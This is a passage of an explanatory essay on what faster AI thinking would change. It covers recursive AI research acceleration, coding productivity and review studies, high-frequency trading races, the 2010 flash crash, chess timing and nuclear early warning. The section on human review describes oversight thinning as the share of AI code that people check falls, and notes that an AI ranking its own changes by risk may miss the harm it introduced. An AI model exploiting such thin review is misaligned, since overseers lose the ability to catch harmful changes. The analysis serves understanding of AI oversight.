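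They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported becoming four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Doubling efficiency would then increase research effort by only 48%, and each further round would add less. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

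Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they think the benefit per point is rising, which an average over the whole period could hide. In a note published by METR (2026), which measures AI abilities, two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a loop could become self-amplifying before anyone saw progress speed up, and that progress can be fast without such a loop. The pace of new models is therefore a poor guide to whether a loop has become self-amplifying.

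The acceleration could also stop partway, because some of the algorithms that AI works on may have little room for improvement. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. If a model's training also depends on a process that AI can't improve, that process limits the total speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

The same paper roughly compares the benefit of better AI researchers with that of having more of them. It cites estimates from 2023 which imply that one extra point on the index helps as much as adding 16% to 35% more computing for running the AI. Doubling AI labour would then help as much as gaining 2.3 to 4.6 points. The estimates are old, come from combining separate studies, and assume that quantity can always make up for quality. That assumption looks doubtful, because doubling GPT-5.4 nano's attempts at its failed repair tasks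 from eight to 16 hardly helped.

AI systems seem to be getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at these decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. However, that gain came from a new model, so it doesn't show what the older models would have chosen if they had run faster.

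### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming shows what happens when one stage of a job becomes much faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It matched each developer who started using AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

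| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but finished releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that human work limits the overall gain even more than Amdahl's law implies.

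The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data don't show which, and they don't include software that companies write for themselves.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that sells a software platform to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. They did so in ten months.

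| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Not all of the doubling came from AI. The more cautious estimate from He and colleagues is that AI made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. They describe the results as an upper bound on what other firms should expect, because this firm did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code, where the tools helped most.

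The company's pull requests tripled, while its number of reviewers grew by only half. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the code didn't suddenly get worse, but that figure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

### Which decisions would improve

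As with people, extra thinking time would help an AI most when it already has the facts it needs. Suppose the operator of a power grid has two minutes to decide which lines to disconnect after a fault. The operator already has the readings, and engineers know the equations that describe the grid. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than the operator could do 33 hours of thinking before the deadline, and would probably find a plan she would miss.

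Quick feedback helps too. Suppose a programmer looking for a fault thinks for ten minutes before each attempted fix and then runs a test. If the test takes one second, she can try about six fixes in an hour, and an AI thinking a thousand times faster could try 2,250. If the test takes an hour, the AI has to wait for each result just as she does, so it can try only about one fix an hour. While waiting, it could prepare a next fix for every possible result, but it wouldn't know which to use until the test finished.

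Speed would do much less for hiring, because thinking longer doesn't reveal how a candidate will behave in a year. An AI could read every application closely, which would help if a busy manager had been skimming them and missing something.

### What happens to human review

A person who checks a fast system's decisions becomes the slowest step. If she needs ten minutes for each one, she can check 48 in an eight-hour day. A system that makes one decision per minute, day and night, makes 1,440, so she can check about 3% of them. If the system becomes ten times faster, she can check about 0.3%. Requiring her approval every time would keep her in control, but the system could then act on only 48 decisions a day, however fast it was.

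Organisations seem to be letting the share of reviewed work fall. This happened at the company in He and colleagues' study, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. But among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review.

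Reviewing fewer changes needn't lead to worse decisions if reviewers look at the right ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are harmful and a reviewer has time for 50. If she picks at random, she'll see one harmful change on average. If an AI first ranks the changes by risk and puts 16 of the harmful ones in the top 50, she'll see all 16. A fast AI could put a lot of thought into that ranking, and into writing tests and explanations that make each change quicker to check.

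The AI rated the four harmful changes she never sees as low-risk. If the same model also wrote them, it may have missed the harm for the same reason both times, and running it faster wouldn't change that. She would also need to check a random sample of the changes rated low-risk, even though most of them would turn out to be harmless.

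## What happens when rivals compete on speed?

A trader, a chess player or a general, unlike the power-grid operator and the programmer, faces opponents who react to what they expect her to do, and who may be getting faster too. Speed can then be an advantage without improving anyone's judgement, and a reputation for quick thinking can even be a handicap.

### When it hurts to know more

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent who reasons correctly about probabilities and acts alone. Suppose Jana has a used car that is equally likely to be worth £4,000 or £8,000 to her, and a dealer offers £6,500 for it whatever its condition. If she knows nothing more, she sells it and gains £500 on average. If a free inspection tells her its value, she sells it if it is worth £4,000, gaining £2,500, and keeps it if it is worth £8,000. Her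 average gain rises to £1,250.

The proof compares Jana's options before and after the inspection. Before it, she has to pick one action for both possible results. Afterwards, she can pick the best action for each result, and she is still free to do what she would have done anyway. Extra thinking works the same way for a lone agent, provided it uses no time or other resources.

Instead of the dealer, Jana might sell to a private buyer who values either kind of car at £1,000 more than she does. If neither of them knows the car's condition, they can trade at £6,500 and gain £500 each on average. But if the buyer knows that Jana has had the car inspected, and doesn't know the result, they can't trade a good car. She won't sell one for less than £8,000, and he won't pay that much for a car that might be bad. She can sell only a bad car, for perhaps £4,500, so a free and accurate inspection has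 halved her average gain to £250. Ignoring the inspection wouldn't help, because the buyer can't tell that she has ignored it.

The ability to reconsider can do similar damage. Maya owns the only bakery in a town, and Noor is thinking of opening another. Maya has announced that she will halve her prices the day a rival opens.

| What happens | Maya's profit | Noor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Noor stays out | £10,000 | £0 |
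| Noor opens, Maya halves her prices | £1,000 | −£3,000 |
| Noor opens, Maya keeps her prices | £5,000 | £4,000 |

If Maya is too slow to change her plan once Noor has opened, Noor stays out and Maya earns £10,000. If Noor knows that Maya can rethink in time, she opens, because Maya will then prefer £5,000 to £1,000. Maya's judgement is as good as ever, and keeping her prices is the best choice by that point. She earns £5,000 less because Noor can predict that choice. A binding promise to sell her customers half-price bread would restore her old position, because she could no longer reconsider.

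### Races where only the order matters

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and its price on one rises from £10.00 to £10.02. For a moment, somebody's offer to sell at £10.00 still stands on the other. Only the first trader to accept it gains the 2p per share. Every trader competing for the offer knows what to do, so better judgement wouldn't help any of them.

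Suppose two equally fast firms split £20 million a year from such races, and a slightly faster connection costs £8 million a year. The table shows what one firm earns.

| | Rival doesn't upgrade | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't upgrade | £10 million | £0 |
| Firm upgrades | £12 million | £2 million |

Each firm earns more by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and each earns £2 million instead of £10 million. If both then became ten times faster, each would still win half the races.

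Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of the exchanges. An exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so even when many firms see the same news at once, only the first to respond gets the trade. They propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills them at a single price.

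In a batch auction, a firm with a lead of five millionths of a second benefits only if the news arrives in the last five millionths of a second before the auction closes. That happens about one time in 20,000. The rest of the time, slower firms' orders get in too, and the firms have to compete on price. They would bid the £10.00 shares up to nearly £10.02, so most of the gain would go to the seller. She would also usually have time to withdraw her offer.

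### What the races cost

These races are hard to measure because ordinary market data record only successful orders, which leaves out the losers. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts. NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, gives the total as 2.2 billion.

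A typical large company's shares had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and those races made up about 22% of trading in such shares. The winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82% of the races and lost 87% of them, because the firms fast enough to win often were usually racing each other.

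The average prize was only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. But other investors pay for the races through the *spread*, the gap between the prices at which a firm offers to buy and sell shares. Firms widen it to protect themselves against faster traders who accept outdated offers. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that race profits came to about 53p for every £10,000 of shares traded outside races, where the spread cost investors a little over £3. On these figures, removing the races would cut that cost by about 17%.

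By one estimate, about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. That figure is much less certain than the count of races, because it is extrapolated from one exchange in one period.

### The case for fast trading

Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that it makes markets cheaper to use. A firm that can quickly withdraw an outdated offer takes less risk in making one, so it can offer a narrower spread. Coughlan and Orlov (2022), in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Quality*, studied nine futures markets over ten years and found that spreads were narrower when fast traders participated more. Spreads were wider when fast traders were aggressively selling off or buying back their positions, but the narrowing effect was larger overall. This evidence is mostly correlational, and fast traders may simply prefer markets that already work well.

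The defence and the criticism can largely be reconciled. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from trading floors to computers has made trading cheaper on the whole. However, most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. Replacing a person with a computer that updates its prices every second may well have helped investors a lot, but cutting the last few microseconds mainly decides which firm gets the £2. Batch auctions aim to keep the benefits of computerised trading without the race for speed.

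### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the two main US market regulators published their explanation that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Investors were already worried about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand.

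High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon started selling them. With few other buyers left, they began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program responded to this churning as if it were real demand. At 9% of the volume, it would sell about 2,400 more contracts, 12 times as many as the fast traders had absorbed.

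At 2:45:28 p.m., a safety mechanism on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Many individual shares were still in trouble because firms that normally traded them had switched off their systems to check what was happening. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

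In their executive summary, the regulators blame the interaction between a large automated sale and other trading programs, and warn that high trading volume is a poor sign of how easily a market can absorb sales. They don't name high-frequency trading as the cause. Their most direct comment on speed is that slower buyers may have been "either unable or unwilling" to step in because prices were moving so fast.

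People drew opposite lessons from this. Paul Kanjorski, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on capital markets, said the report confirmed that "faster markets do not always lead to better markets", according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). An analyst in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* thought the main point was that high-frequency traders weren't responsible. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trading records in *The Flash Crash* (2010) and concluded that fast traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of everyone else when buyers were scarce. The explanation may be incomplete, since in 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

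The seller's main mistake was to use a rule that ignored price. A faster computer would have applied the same rule sooner, but selling more slowly would have given buyers time to arrive. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommend more short pauses like the five-second one. Budish and colleagues claimed in a letter to the futures regulator that batch auctions would make small crashes of this kind less likely, but they had no market running such auctions to test that prediction on.

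### Thinking on the opponent's time

In chess, a player's clock runs only on her own turn, but her opponent can think during it too. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) models this mathematically. Thinking longer may uncover a strong move, but it also gives the opponent time to prepare a reply.

In his example, the player to move can play safe for a payoff of 0 or attack. The attack is worth 1 if the opponent has no defence ready, and at most 0 otherwise. Working out the attack takes four units of analysis, and so does working out the defence. The attacker does two units per minute (the model has abstract periods, which I'll call minutes). The defender does one unit per minute, both while the attacker thinks and during the single minute she has on her own clock.

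The attack is therefore ready after two minutes, but it no longer works if the attacker waits three, because the defence is ready by then. She should attack after exactly two minutes.

The same formulas show what happens when one or both of them speed up.

| Who thinks twice as fast | Attack ready after | Defence ready if attacker waits | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 |
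| Attacker only | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 1 |
| Defender only | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 0 |
| Both | 1 minute | 1 minute | 0 |

Doubling both players' speed removes the attacker's advantage. The defender's last minute now gives her two units of analysis instead of one, enough to complete her defence in time. If she had no time of her own, the attack would take two minutes at normal speed and one at double speed, while the defence would take four and two, so the attack would work at either speed. An equal speed-up can therefore favour one player, and which one depends on how the clocks are set.

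An equal speed-up can still improve judgement. Suppose an attack allows 100 possible replies, each player can examine ten per minute, and the attacker has eight minutes. She needs to check every reply to be sure the attack is sound, but she runs out of time after 80. If both players think twice as fast, she can check all 100 in five minutes and know whether the attack works, though she has less chance of catching her opponent unprepared.

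Seven assumes that each player can see exactly how well prepared the other is, which real chess players can't. He also proves his results without testing them on players, so they show how an advantage could arise or vanish, but not how often it does.

### Faster decisions in a military crisis

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has worried about similar races between armies since at least 2019. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which he asked how autonomous weapons might affect arms races and the risk of escalation in war. He returns to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which sets out the arguments on both sides.

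Armies want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent can respond. If both sides expect a war to move that quickly, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt *launch on warning*, firing as soon as sensors report an attack, or give local commanders advance permission to fire. Horowitz adds that hurried people rely more on snap judgements. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in a US Air Force journal, also predicts that AI will speed up warfare and leave less time for decisions.

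The counterargument is that AI could also recognise a missile launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of the same calculation. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the military needs eight to confirm the launch and five to carry out an order. The leader has seven minutes to decide. If AI cuts confirmation to two minutes, she has 13. But if the rival then builds a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, she has only five, fewer than the original seven.

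Extra minutes matter because most alarms are likely to be false. If a warning system never missed an attack but raised a false alarm once every ten years, and real attacks came once in a thousand years, about 99% of its alarms would be false. In 1983, a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. A faster system would have given the same false report sooner, which would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to question it.

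Horowitz fears that people who trust an AI warning system too much would stop questioning it, or that governments would cut the number of officers watching it. Developers would also have to train the AI on simulated nuclear launches because there are very few real ones to learn from. But he points out that armed forces want equipment that works and leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to keep a human involved in every decision to use them, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay in control, though neither commitment guarantees that the human will have enough time to think.

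Horowitz thinks much depends on whether a country is confident it could still retaliate after being attacked. A country with well-hidden submarines can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. A country that expects to lose its missiles in the first strike has to decide before they are destroyed, so it has more reason to hand decisions to fast machines. AI could make this worse by helping each side find the other's submarines and mobile launchers, although Horowitz thinks tracking them well enough to destroy them all would be very hard. Secure forces reduce what either side gains by being first, much as a batch auction does.

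Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that it was too early to decide between the two arguments on the evidence, because countries had only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems. He expects the danger to be too much trust in a new system at first, and perhaps too little once it has improved. He suggests an agreement between rivals to share information about incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea.
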